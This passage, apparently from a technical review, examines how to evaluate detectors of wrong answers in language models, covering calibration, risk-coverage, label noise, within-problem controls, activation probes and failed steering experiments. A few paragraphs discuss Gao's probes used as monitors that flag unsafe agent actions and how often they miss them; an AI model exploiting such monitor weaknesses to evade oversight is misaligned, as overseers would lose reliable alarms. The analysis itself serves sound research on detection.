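*HalluScan* (2026) measures calibration by sorting answers into ten bins by predicted probability, then averaging the gaps between the predicted and actual rates, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A good score alone doesn't show that a detector is useful. If 5% of answers are wrong, a detector that gives every answer a 5% chance of error is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Calibration matters to an operator who shows the probability to users or weighs it against the harm a mistake could do, but much less to one who only needs a cut-off.

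A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the system withholds its most suspicious answers. Coverage is the share of answers kept, and risk is the error rate among them. If 5% of 10,000 answers are wrong, withholding everything above the lenient threshold removes 1,300 answers and leaves 8,700, of which 150 are wrong. This gives a risk of 1.7% at 87% coverage. The strict threshold gives a risk of 3.6% at 98% coverage. Withholding answers at random would leave the risk at 5%.

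This curve is probably the most useful of these measures for an operator who can decline to answer or pass a question to a person. An operator who sends alarms to reviewers needs precision and recall at a false-positive rate the reviewers can handle. Both have to reflect the base rate of errors in deployment.

The false-positive rate must also be measured over the right unit, which may be a whole task rather than a single check. Gao points out that an AI agent may trigger a monitor many times during one task. If a detector has a 5% false-positive rate per check and makes ten independent checks during a task, it will interrupt 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the tasks in which nothing is wrong.

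The threshold is also an estimate. A developer who sets it at the highest score among 59 independent right answers can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. To have the same confidence in a 1% limit, the developer needs 299 right answers. In both cases, the answers must resemble those the model gives in deployment. On simulated agent tasks, Gao's thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% in the test. With its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, another of Gao's probes caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe action, although its AUROC on these tasks was 0.922.

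### What the metric adds

A probe may have a high AUROC only because it picks up something that is easy to measure without activations, such as the length of the question. Its incremental value is the improvement it brings to a detector that already has the cheap information:

gain = AUROC(baseline + activations) − AUROC(baseline)

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* uses a baseline that covers the content, form and text of the answer, the prompt, and output confidence, including agreement among repeated answers. A separate classifier scores each kind of information, and a final classifier combines the scores. The researchers then add a score from the activations and test the final classifier with and without it on the same answers.

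A probe's AUROC alone was a poor guide to how much the probe added to the baseline. For a Qwen model, the probe's AUROC was higher on recalling identifiers from a security database (0.944) than on multiple-choice questions (0.829), but the probe added much less on the recall task.

A weaker baseline makes the gain look bigger. For the Llama model's multiple-choice answers, the researchers changed only the answer text in the baseline. Adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.060 when that text was just the chosen option, and by 0.039, from 0.769 to 0.808, when it also included the model's full response. The smaller gain is still useful. If the scores for correct and incorrect answers are normally distributed with equal variance, the detector would catch about 48% of errors instead of 40% at a 10% false-positive rate.

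Small test sets can make it impossible to tell whether a complicated method beats a simple one. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) uses 200 trivia questions to compare detectors that look only at the output. For one of the two models, a simple score for overlapping wording came first, with an AUROC of 0.836. But the models answered only 5 to 12 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence intervals were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide, so the simple score was statistically tied with the others. The precision of an AUROC depends largely on the size of the rarer group, which was the correct answers in this test but would normally be the errors on live traffic.

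A text-only classifier is another useful baseline. Hussain and Kantarcioglu run one alongside every detector, because a high score from text alone suggests that the benchmark's wording reveals the answers. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared a probe with a text classifier on the first step of a model's written solutions to maths problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.787 (interval 0.634 to 0.840) and the text classifier 0.590. This result is too weak to support their conclusion that the error signal is hidden from the model's text, because their text classifier only weighs how often words occur, and a language model reading the same step might do better.

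### Comparing answers to the same question

Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets it right nine times, then answers a hard question ten times and gets it right once. A detector that uses only the question gives all ten easy answers a low score and all ten hard answers a high one. Of the 100 ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, it ranks 81 correctly and one incorrectly. The other 18 are ties, which count as half. Its AUROC is 0.90, even though it uses no information about the individual answers.

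The within-problem control removes this effect by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The question-only detector then scores exactly 0.5. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation as

AUROC(all pairs) = λ · AUROC(same question) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(different questions)

where λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18. Most benchmarks take one answer per question, which makes λ zero, so the usual AUROC contains no comparison of this kind at all. Sampling more answers doesn't fix this unless the researcher calculates the within-problem score separately. With 100 questions and five right and five wrong answers to each, λ is still only 0.01.

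Bulut first measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct, using 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The predictor for each solution was the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem, and most problems had only one other attempt. This predictor had an AUROC of 0.873 without using the content of the solution.

Bulut then rebuilt a published probe that reads activations after the first four tokens of a solution. The data were a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to 128 maths problems, with 256 solutions per problem. The probe's AUROC across problems was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions, it was 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527. A new probe, trained after removing each problem's average activation, reached 0.556 at 32 tokens.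 The activations therefore contain some information about the individual attempt, but on average only a little this early.

The result covers only mathematics and the first 512 tokens of each solution. It doesn't rule out a stronger signal later, for example at the tokens that contain the final answer.

As a control, Yuan and colleagues also compared right and wrong complete solutions to the same problem. They sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems with both right and wrong ones, which left 13 to 24 per model. In four models, wrong solutions scored higher by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, that corresponds to AUROCs of roughly 0.54 to 0.69. For the model whose probe had reached 0.953 across problems, the AUROC would be about 0.65. In a fifth model, which had extra training in reasoning, wrong solutions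 scored 0.30 standard deviations lower, though with 14 problems this could be chance.

A low within-problem score matters if an operator wants to choose the best of several answers to one question. To send hard questions to a stronger model, the operator needs only a signal of question difficulty, which a classifier that reads only the question might provide with less compute.

### How faulty labels distort the number

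The measures above assume that the wrong answers are known, but a program usually judges which ones are wrong. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and a reference answer, even if the words are not next to each other. It combines the fractions of the two texts that this sequence covers into a score between 0 and 1. Studies commonly count answers that score below 0.3 as wrong.

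If the reference is "Hartford", the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" scores 0.29, so the rule marks it wrong. If the reference is "Hartford, Connecticut", the answer "New Haven, Connecticut" scores 0.40, so the rule marks it correct.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, scored six detectors twice, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with labels from a language model that judged whether each answer matched the reference in meaning. They also asked people to check 200 answers, including many on which the two methods disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement with people was 0.72 for the model judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The choice of answers probably makes ROUGE-L look worse than it would on a random sample.

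The largest fall was on search-engine questions answered by a Mistral model, where the AUROC of perplexity dropped from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% fall, apparently by dividing the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score gives 31%. Perplexity is a form of output confidence, but the AUROC of EigenScore, which uses activations, also dropped, from 0.873 to 0.669. With a Llama model, however, perplexity did slightly better on average under the judge's labels, and semantic entropy hardly changed.

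Answer length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE-L penalises long answers, and EigenScore correlated with length at 0.83 for the Llama model and 0.89 for the Mistral model. The detector and the labels therefore agree partly because both depend on length. When the researchers repeated each answer four times, one AUROC based on ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Answer length also predicted errors well under the judge's labels. For the Mistral model, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.693, against 0.694 for EigenScore and 0.732 for semantic entropy. For the Llama model, length was further behind, at 0.671 against 0.747 and 0.773. Some of length's predictive power may be real, since accuracy fell from 70% to 60% when the researchers asked for long answers instead of concise ones.

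Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what labelling mistakes do to the AUROC. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's score, their formula reduces to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

where a is the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b is the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. Suppose the labels are mistaken for a random 5% of answers. In the example with 500 wrong answers among 10,000, the "wrong" group then contains 475 real errors and 475 correct answers, so b is only 0.5. The true AUROC of 0.90 shows up as 0.70. If half of all answers were wrong, the same labels would give 0.86. Studies of rare errors therefore need much better labels than studies of common ones.

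Random mistakes in the correctness labels pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 but should not change the detectors' ranking. Mistakes that correlate with a detector's score can raise or lower its AUROC and change the ranking. Santilli and colleagues found this effect with response length across four datasets, four models and eight detection methods. Two baselines that measured only length were competitive when the labels were based on word overlap, but came last when the labels came from model judges.

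That last result seems to contradict Janiak and colleagues, who found length competitive under a model judge as well. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief, complete sentence, which leaves little room for length to vary, whereas the models that Janiak and colleagues used often ignored instructions to be brief. A length baseline takes little compute, so a study can simply run one. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) goes further and divides its test answers into four groups by length. Its detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in each group, although it was 0.865, with wide uncertainty, among the 31 longest answers.

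Model judges make mistakes too. On 450 short answers, the judge that Santilli and colleagues tested agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found less agreement on dialogue and question-answering datasets. GPT-4, on average the best of their individual labelling methods, scored only 0.74 on a measure of agreement where guessing gives 0.50 to 0.56.

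### What a study should report

To be usable in deployment, a result needs at least the following:

- The standard for an error, the method of labelling, and how often the labels match human judgement on a random sample.
- The base rate, the number of wrong answers, and the source of the questions and answers, including whether the prompts could give the answers away.
- The share of errors caught at one or more low false-positive rates, using thresholds chosen on separate data, together with the false-positive rate that the test actually produced.
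- Precision, or risk and coverage, recalculated for the base rates an operator might expect.
- The unit that can trigger an alarm, such as a token, an answer or a whole task.
- The AUROC of a baseline that includes the question, the answer's length and text, and output confidence, then the AUROC of the internal metric alone and of the two together.
- A within-problem score, if the detector is supposed to judge individual answers.
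- Confidence intervals that treat all answers to one question as a group, because they aren't independent.
- The time and computation the detector adds.

An operator must also decide how costly a missed error is compared with a false alarm, which no benchmark can settle.

Gao applied a similar but stricter standard to four test settings, and none of the results supported a claim that the monitor was ready to raise alarms. In one setting, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent safe cases for setting the threshold. Even keeping the false-positive rate to 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 29 such cases.

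## How well do internal metrics predict false statements?

Probes tend to be better than output confidence at detecting false statements when the answer is long, or when the model gives the same answer every time. On short trivia answers the two perform more similarly, and output confidence often does better. This evidence all comes from benchmarks, although some of the questions are about real company filings and others are from medical licensing exams.

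### Invented details in long answers

A long answer can contain one wrong date among twenty correct ones, so a single score for the whole answer doesn't help a reader much. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, describes a probe that scores every token as the model writes it, to detect invented entities such as names, organisations, dates and citations. An entity occupies particular tokens, so a detector can flag it as soon as it appears, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

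The researchers asked models about technical topics, famous people, scientific references and landmark court cases, and requested as many names, numbers and dates as possible. This probably produces more made-up details than ordinary use would. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and marked each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated, so a true detail was counted as hallucinated if the search failed to find it.

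To check these labels, the researchers had a person search the web independently, and that person agreed with the labelling model on 84% of 50 entities. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling model found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

The simpler of the two detectors is a linear probe on the residual stream, 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because the mistake may lie in just one token, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". The second detector, a LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the weights of the layers below it. This improves detection, but changing the weights may also change what the model writes.

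The table gives AUROCs for two Llama models. LongFact contains general prompts, HealthBench contains medical prompts that the researchers kept out of training, and TriviaQA contains questions with short answers. The output scores are perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy.

| Test | Model | Best output score | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
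| LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |

In the paper's headline comparison for the larger model, the LoRA probe scored 0.90 and semantic entropy scored 0.71. The linear probe, which doesn't change the model, scored 0.87. At a 10% false-positive rate on LongFact, semantic entropy detected 39% of the hallucinated entities in the larger model's answers, the linear probe 65% and the LoRA probe 72%. The researchers had to adapt semantic entropy to long answers, so a different adaptation might do better.

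The side effects of the LoRA probe seem manageable. When the researchers penalised it for changing the smaller model's output probabilities, its AUROC was still 0.890, and a model judge chose the altered model's answers over the original's 52.8% of the time.

The label errors are harder to dismiss. If the labelling model made random mistakes at the rates found in the Wikipedia test, then by the formula of Santilli and colleagues, even a perfect detector would get a measured AUROC of at most about 0.82, whatever the share of invented entities. The LoRA probes got about 0.90, so the labelling model may be more accurate on ordinary answers than on doctored encyclopedia text, or the probes may repeat some of its mistakes because they learned from its labels. For example, both might classify a true detail as invented if it is hard to find online. In that case, part of the probes' lead over semantic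 entropy, which was not trained on these labels, would come from imitating the labelling model. Human agreement on 50 entities is too little evidence to decide between these explanations.

Labelling long answers this way is expensive, but training on trivia instead doesn't work well. Linear probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind when tested on long ones, however many short answers were in the training set. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones.

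The researchers also ran each of five models' LoRA probes on text that the other models had written. The AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. A customer of a closed model could therefore, in principle, pass its answers through an open model and probe that one, though this would take extra computation. The small loss also suggests that the probes mostly don't depend on uncertainty internal to the model that wrote the text, because probing a second model as it reads the finished text works nearly as well. The probes seem to rely more on what a model can recognise when reading, such as a doubtful name. Probes on larger models worked better on text from all the models, which is consistent with this explanation, although those probes also had more trainable weights.

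Obeso and colleagues don't consider the detectors ready for production. In their test, a probe could interrupt Llama-3.3-70B on hard factual questions and replace its answer with "I don't know". Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Interrupting often enough to reduce hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The method can also miss false relations between real things, such as crediting a scientist with someone else's discovery.

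*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on long answers with models of up to 405 billion parameters. The probes performed about as well as methods that sample many answers, with up to 100 times less computation. For an operator of a model that size, this saving may matter more than a large lead in accuracy.

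### Short answers

The trivia results for Llama-3.1-8B, where token entropy beat the linear probe, fit a wider pattern in smaller models. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with output confidence on 500 TriviaQA questions, using seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, adjusted for length. For the probe, they reported the best result from the first five token positions of the response, starting just before the first word.

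Confidence scored higher than the probe in the five largest models, by 0.023 to 0.101. The largest gap was in Pythia-6.9B, where confidence scored 0.761 and the probe scored 0.660. The paper's abstract gives this gap as 0.157, which doesn't match its results table. The probe scored slightly higher in the two smallest models, but neither method worked well there.

Choosing the best token position after the fact should have favoured the probe, so an unlucky choice of token doesn't explain the result. The small training set is a more likely weakness, since each probe was trained on about 400 answers, while Obeso and colleagues used thousands. Model size seems to matter too, since their linear probe beat token entropy by 0.11 on the same kind of question in a 70-billion-parameter model.

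Roy and colleagues argue that the probe's main advantage is that it gives a signal before the model starts answering. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the AUROC was 0.663 before the first word and 0.580 four tokens later. But they ran this comparison on seven models, and the smallest p-value was 0.012. A standard correction for seven tests requires a p-value below 0.007, so none of the differences is significant after correction, although the paper reports that one is. The early signal exists in some models, but its AUROC never exceeded 0.663, which is weak for deciding whether to block an answer.

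Sometimes the answer's text is enough to predict an error. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, an answer to the recall task was wrong if it contained a security identifier missing from the database. A classifier that saw only the identifiers in the Qwen model's answers reached an AUROC of 0.983. Probing the model on a separate statement for each identifier raised the AUROC of the probe alone from 0.944 to 0.978, but barely changed how much the probe added to the full output baseline.

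The same identifiers could appear in both training and test answers, so the classifier may have learned which invented identifiers the model tends to repeat. That would not help with newly invented identifiers, for which activations could add more than this test suggests.

### Answers the model repeats every time

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) used financial questions to test how well probes catch wrong answers that a model repeats every time it is asked. Each prompt contained an excerpt from a real company filing, and the model had to find up to three figures and calculate something from them, such as a percentage change. The FinQA dataset supplied about 6,100 questions about large US companies, and the TAT-QA dataset supplied 1,138 questions about tables in annual reports.

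Three models with eight or nine billion parameters wrote out their reasoning and ended with a number. A program compared this number with the reference answer, allowing a 2% difference and accepting equivalent units. Wang then sampled eight more answers and called the original confident if all eight agreed with it. On FinQA, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

The probe read the residual stream two-thirds of the way through the model, averaged over all the tokens of the answer. Wang fixed this design in advance and kept questions about the same document together when splitting the data. The baseline was a classifier trained on four output scores, three from token probabilities and one from P(True). These are the AUROCs on FinQA:

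| Model | Output, all answers | Probe, all answers | Output, confident answers | Probe, confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.705 | 0.786 | 0.646 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.540 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.646 | 0.755 |

Across both datasets, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.77 on confident answers, while the best single output score for each model reached 0.55 to 0.63. The TAT-QA results are uncertain because they are based on only 44 to 74 confident errors per model, and for two of the three models the probe's lead could be due to chance. Across all TAT-QA answers, not just the confident ones, the probe and the output classifier tied.

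Restricting the test to confident answers was bound to make the output scores worse at predicting errors. For Qwen3-8B on FinQA, about 91% of right answers were confident, compared with 63% of wrong ones. A detector that used only whether the eight samples agreed would therefore have an AUROC of 0.64 over all answers. Among confident answers, where the samples always agree, its AUROC would be exactly 0.50. Token probabilities and P(True) partly measure the same thing as agreement, so they also become much less useful. The probe's scores correlated only moderately with agreement (0.28 to 0.48), and its performance fell little.

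This explains part of the conflict with Roy and colleagues, who scored all answers together, including the many on which the model was visibly unsure. It can't explain all of it, because Wang's probe also led across all FinQA answers, though only by 0.02 to 0.08. Other differences between the studies could also matter. Roy and colleagues asked models to recall facts, while Wang's study asked them to calculate from a text in the prompt. Wang's probe was also trained on about twelve times as many answers and used the whole response instead of one token. Neither study tested the effects of these differences separately.

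Output confidence could still outperform the probe on Wang's data, but it required more computation. Over all of Llama-3.1-8B's FinQA answers, agreement among the eight samples had an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.764 for the probe. Repeated sampling worked well here because it reveals uncertainty, and the model was uncertain on most questions.

A probe that read only the prompt reached 0.70 to 0.73 on the confident FinQA answers, so most of the signal comes from the question rather than the particular answer. A probe that relies on the question would score poorly under Bulut's within-problem control, but that hardly matters here, because if a model gives the same answer every time, finding its wrong answers is the same as finding the questions it gets wrong.

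Wang trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, but didn't test a classifier that reads only the question's text. Although this copy had learned nothing, the probe reached 0.625 on an 800-question pilot by picking up surface features of the text. A fair baseline for the results is therefore about 0.63 instead of 0.5, which removes a good part of the apparent success.

Many of the errors were reasoning mistakes more than false recall. In 38% to 53% of the confident errors, the model reported the wrong result even though its reasoning contained all the right figures. Relative to output scores, the probes did best on these errors and on answers with the wrong sign.

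Wang also calculated how many errors a human reviewer would find by using the probe to choose which answers to check. Nearly a quarter of Qwen3-8B's confident FinQA answers were wrong, which is a high base rate. Of the 5% of these answers that the probe scored as most likely to be wrong, 79% were wrong, but checking them would find only 17% of the confident errors. Checking 30% would find 60% of the confident errors, and 45% of the checked answers would be wrong. If the reviewer checked 20% of all answers, confident or not, using the probe would find 45% of the errors, compared with 38% for the output classifier and 20% for random checks.

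### Medical questions

Results on medical text are less encouraging. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of 10,178 medical exam questions ten times, with written reasoning. A probe on the last token predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.716 on held-out answers from this collection, but only 0.610 on a separate test set. Liu attributes most of the drop to a change in sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. If that is right, an operator could worsen the probe's predictions by changing the temperature.

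On the separate test, the best of five output scores that need only one answer did worse than the probe, at 0.569. The probe's lead is probably real but makes little practical difference. If the scores follow normal distributions of equal width, the probe would catch about 19% of errors at a 10% false-positive rate, and the output score about 15%. Agreement among the ten answers reached 0.804, though this figure seems to come from the original collection, where the probe had 0.716. In either case, agreement detected errors better than the probe, but it requires generating ten answers.

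Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, paired each of 500 exam questions with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the question-answer pairs in several styles, from textbook prose to casual chat. They then asked four models with two to eight billion parameters whether each answer was medically correct. The probe read the activation just before the model's reply.

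The probe outperformed token entropy and agreement among repeated samples by 0.06 to 0.11, but only matched the probability the model gave to "yes". A developer could get about the same accuracy by asking the model and reading that probability, without using the activations. The agreement baseline used only three extra samples, so it was fairly weak. The probe's raw scores were also badly calibrated.

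Because the answers were prepared, these results may not carry over to answers the models write themselves. Mishra and colleagues' most realistic test used 84 unedited questions from members of the public, with claims based on clinicians' replies. Neither medical study involved a doctor or patient acting on an answer.

### Correcting the error by steering

If a direction in the activations separates true answers from false ones, shifting the activations along it might turn a false answer into a true one. Roy and colleagues tried this on all seven of their models. They took the difference between the average activations of wrong and right answers and added it to the residual stream at one layer, just before the model began to answer, using three strengths in each direction. Steering corrected none of the models' roughly 2,400 wrong answers.

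A result of exactly zero is a little suspicious, because even a random disturbance should occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one. Roy and colleagues describe no control in which the same procedure changed some other behaviour, so the intervention may have been too weak or too brief to do anything. They acknowledge that intervening at several layers or positions at once might work.

Liu's steering experiments are stronger evidence. He focused on questions that the model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but still sometimes got wrong. These errors should be the easiest to fix, because the model can produce the right answer. He tried 29 steering configurations, including some that steered several layers at once and some that used directions taken from the probe, on 1,273 questions. None improved accuracy noticeably. The same code successfully steered the model's refusals,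 so the failure wasn't due to a simple bug. By contrast, taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the test questions by 7.4 percentage points.

Steering may have failed because the error direction overlaps with what the model needs to answer at all. When Liu removed the direction from the activations, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. Pushing activations along the part shared by different kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The direction therefore has some causal role in answering, but increasing or decreasing it doesn't correct the answer. Both studies used fixed pushes in models of at most eight billion parameters. Liu notes that earlier researchers successfully steered models on factual recall, so the method may work for some other false statements.

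## Can internal metrics predict failures in reasoning, code and agent tasks?

Probes can predict failures on all three kinds of task, often with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.9. But much of their signal reflects how hard the task is, and on some tests even cruder information, such as which programming language a request uses, would predict failures well. Developers can use the signal to choose which model should answer a question, with modest savings, but attempts to correct a model's reasoning with it have mostly failed. All the evidence here comes from benchmarks, and none of the studies followed an agent through a long task.

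### Mathematical reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can make a mistake and still report full confidence in its answer. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a farmer with 52 cows that each produce five litres of milk a day. Asked for a week's total, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7, and rated its confidence at 5 out of 5. The probe, which uses the model's internal states, gave this solution an error score of 0.93.

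To train the probe, they had the model attempt 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They recorded the activation at the last token of each solution and fitted a logistic regression at each candidate layer. They chose the layer by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats until every example has been tested.

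On 200 new problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five sampled answers, 0.721 for P(True) and 0.674 for the model's stated confidence. The model's average stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

The other models had lower scores on new problems:

| Model | AUROC in cross-validation (100 problems) | AUROC on new problems (200) |
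|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.884 | 0.852 |

Yuan and colleagues report scores above 0.9 for five of their nine models, but these are the cross-validated scores they also used to pick the layer. Four of the models, including the two largest, have no score on new problems. Only one of the other five has a score above 0.9 on new problems.

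Even the 0.953 figure is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 0.800 for the same model at the same token position, this time on 89 solutions, and doesn't explain the difference. The claim that the first reasoning step already gives 98% of the full performance comes from comparing that step's 0.787 with 0.800. Compared with 0.953, it would be 83%.

Some of the highest scores may come from solutions that the model never finished. The listed limits are 512 tokens for written reasoning and 1,024 for "full" outputs. A solution that hits the limit has no final answer, so it counts as wrong, and a probe could easily detect that its last token falls in the middle of a calculation. Two other results fit this explanation. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose probe had the highest cross-validated score (0.977), got only 33% of problems right, compared with 62% for the 7-billion-parameter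 version. With the 3B model, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.917 after training on ten problems, which is very few for learning a subtle signal. The paper doesn't report how many solutions hit the limit, so this remains a guess.

Problem difficulty can explain the signal at the first step, although unfinished solutions can't directly explain it. The signal was much weaker when Yuan and colleagues compared solutions to the same problem.

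### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of turning the signal into better answers, with the 3B and 7B Qwen models. The first was steering. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced the activation h during generation with

h − α(h·w)w

This multiplies the component of h along w by 1 − α, so α = 1 removes the component, and α = 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. Removing the component raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. The largest gain was four points, for the 7B model at α = 8, but the same setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy by six points.

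Next they sampled several solutions to each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 samples, the 3B model reached 62% accuracy this way, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. A perfect choice would have reached 88%, the share of problems where at least one of the 12 solutions was right. For the 7B model, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. A probe that mostly detects hard problems would produce this result, because it would give similar scores to all 12 solutions to the same problem. Orgad and colleagues had much more success with this method on some trivia questions, so how well it works may depend on the task.

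The third attempt was to have the model revise its solutions. Revising all of them lowered accuracy by three points in both models. Revising only the wrong ones, identified from the reference answers, raised accuracy by one point. A perfect detector would have helped very little, because the model usually couldn't find the right answer on a second try.

Finally, they took problems the model solved only some of the time and copied activations from a correct solution into a new attempt. Full replacement cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and a half-and-half blend cut it to zero. But subtracting the error direction on the same problems raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that all four interventions fail. This gain is weak evidence of success, because the test probably had only 15 problems and the model probably went from five right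 answers to seven. All the percentages for that model are multiples of one fifteenth.

The experiments by Yuan and colleagues support only the claim that these four methods don't reliably improve answers, which is weaker than their conclusion that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. The patching experiment may have failed because activations from one solution don't fit the text of another, which could happen whether or not the error signal has a causal role. In Liu's medical study, removing the error direction made the model less accurate, so the direction had some causal role there.

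### How much the activations change at each step

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, measure what happens inside the model at each reasoning step. For a step with n tokens, they build an n × n table, G, at every layer, containing the similarity between each pair of token activations after centring. They then compare the tables from neighbouring layers by treating each one as a long list of numbers and taking the cosine of the angle between the lists. The step's "reasoning energy" is

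E = Σ [1 − cos(G at layer l, G at layer l + 1)]

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring layers. E is high if the relations between the tokens keep changing through the model, and low if they settle early. Wei and colleagues interpret this as computational effort. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiments don't test it, and every step passes through the same number of layers whatever its energy.

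The study tested three models with three or four billion parameters on six benchmarks of maths, common sense and questions that require several facts. Wrong solutions tended to have lower energy at certain steps, especially near the end. The study fitted a logistic regression to predict errors from each solution's length in tokens and 12 other numbers, seven describing its energy and five describing its sequence of steps.

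The main results use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. When errors are common, a detector can get a high F1 by flagging every answer. If a share b of answers is wrong, that detector has a recall of 1 and a precision of b, so its F1 is 2b/(1 + b). Phi-4-mini got 44.9% of its answers wrong on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so flagging everything would score 0.620. The energy method scored 0.621. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, the method scored within 0.02 of the score for flagging everything. In one of the remaining two, it did much worse. In the other, Gemma-3-4B on competition maths, it scored 0.746, compared with 0.675 for flagging everything.

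The energy method shows more signal when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores the base rate. For Phi-4-mini on GSM8K, it scored 0.644, well above the base rate of 0.449 and the 0.395 for length alone. For Gemma on competition maths, it scored 0.838, but length alone reached 0.779. Length alone did better than the energy method for Phi-4-mini on one set of common-sense questions.

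The comparison with output confidence is probably unfair. For the Llama model, all four output scores were below the base rate on all five benchmarks with usable values. A score consistently worse than guessing would beat guessing if its sign were reversed, so Wei and colleagues may have scored confidence in the wrong direction. On the sixth benchmark, the paper reports an area of exactly zero for these scores, which is impossible when a third of the answers are wrong.

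The method needs the activations from every layer for every token, and Wei and colleagues consider it best suited to offline analysis.

### Predictions before the first word

A detector that reads a finished solution can't save the compute spent generating it. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) probe the model's internal states at the last few tokens of the prompt, after the question and before the answer begins. For maths, they usually sampled five answers and trained the probe to predict whether the most common one would be correct. Averaged over three maths benchmarks, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.85, depending on the model and settings. Classifiers that used only the words of the question scored 0.58 to 0.72.

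With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that has low, medium and high reasoning settings, the probe seemed to get worse as the model got better. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 86.6% at the low setting to 92.0% at the high one, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. However, the accuracy figures are for MATH alone, and the AUROCs are averages over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. The separate results look quite different. They include a fourth benchmark, AMC, which comes from a US school competition and isn't part of the average:

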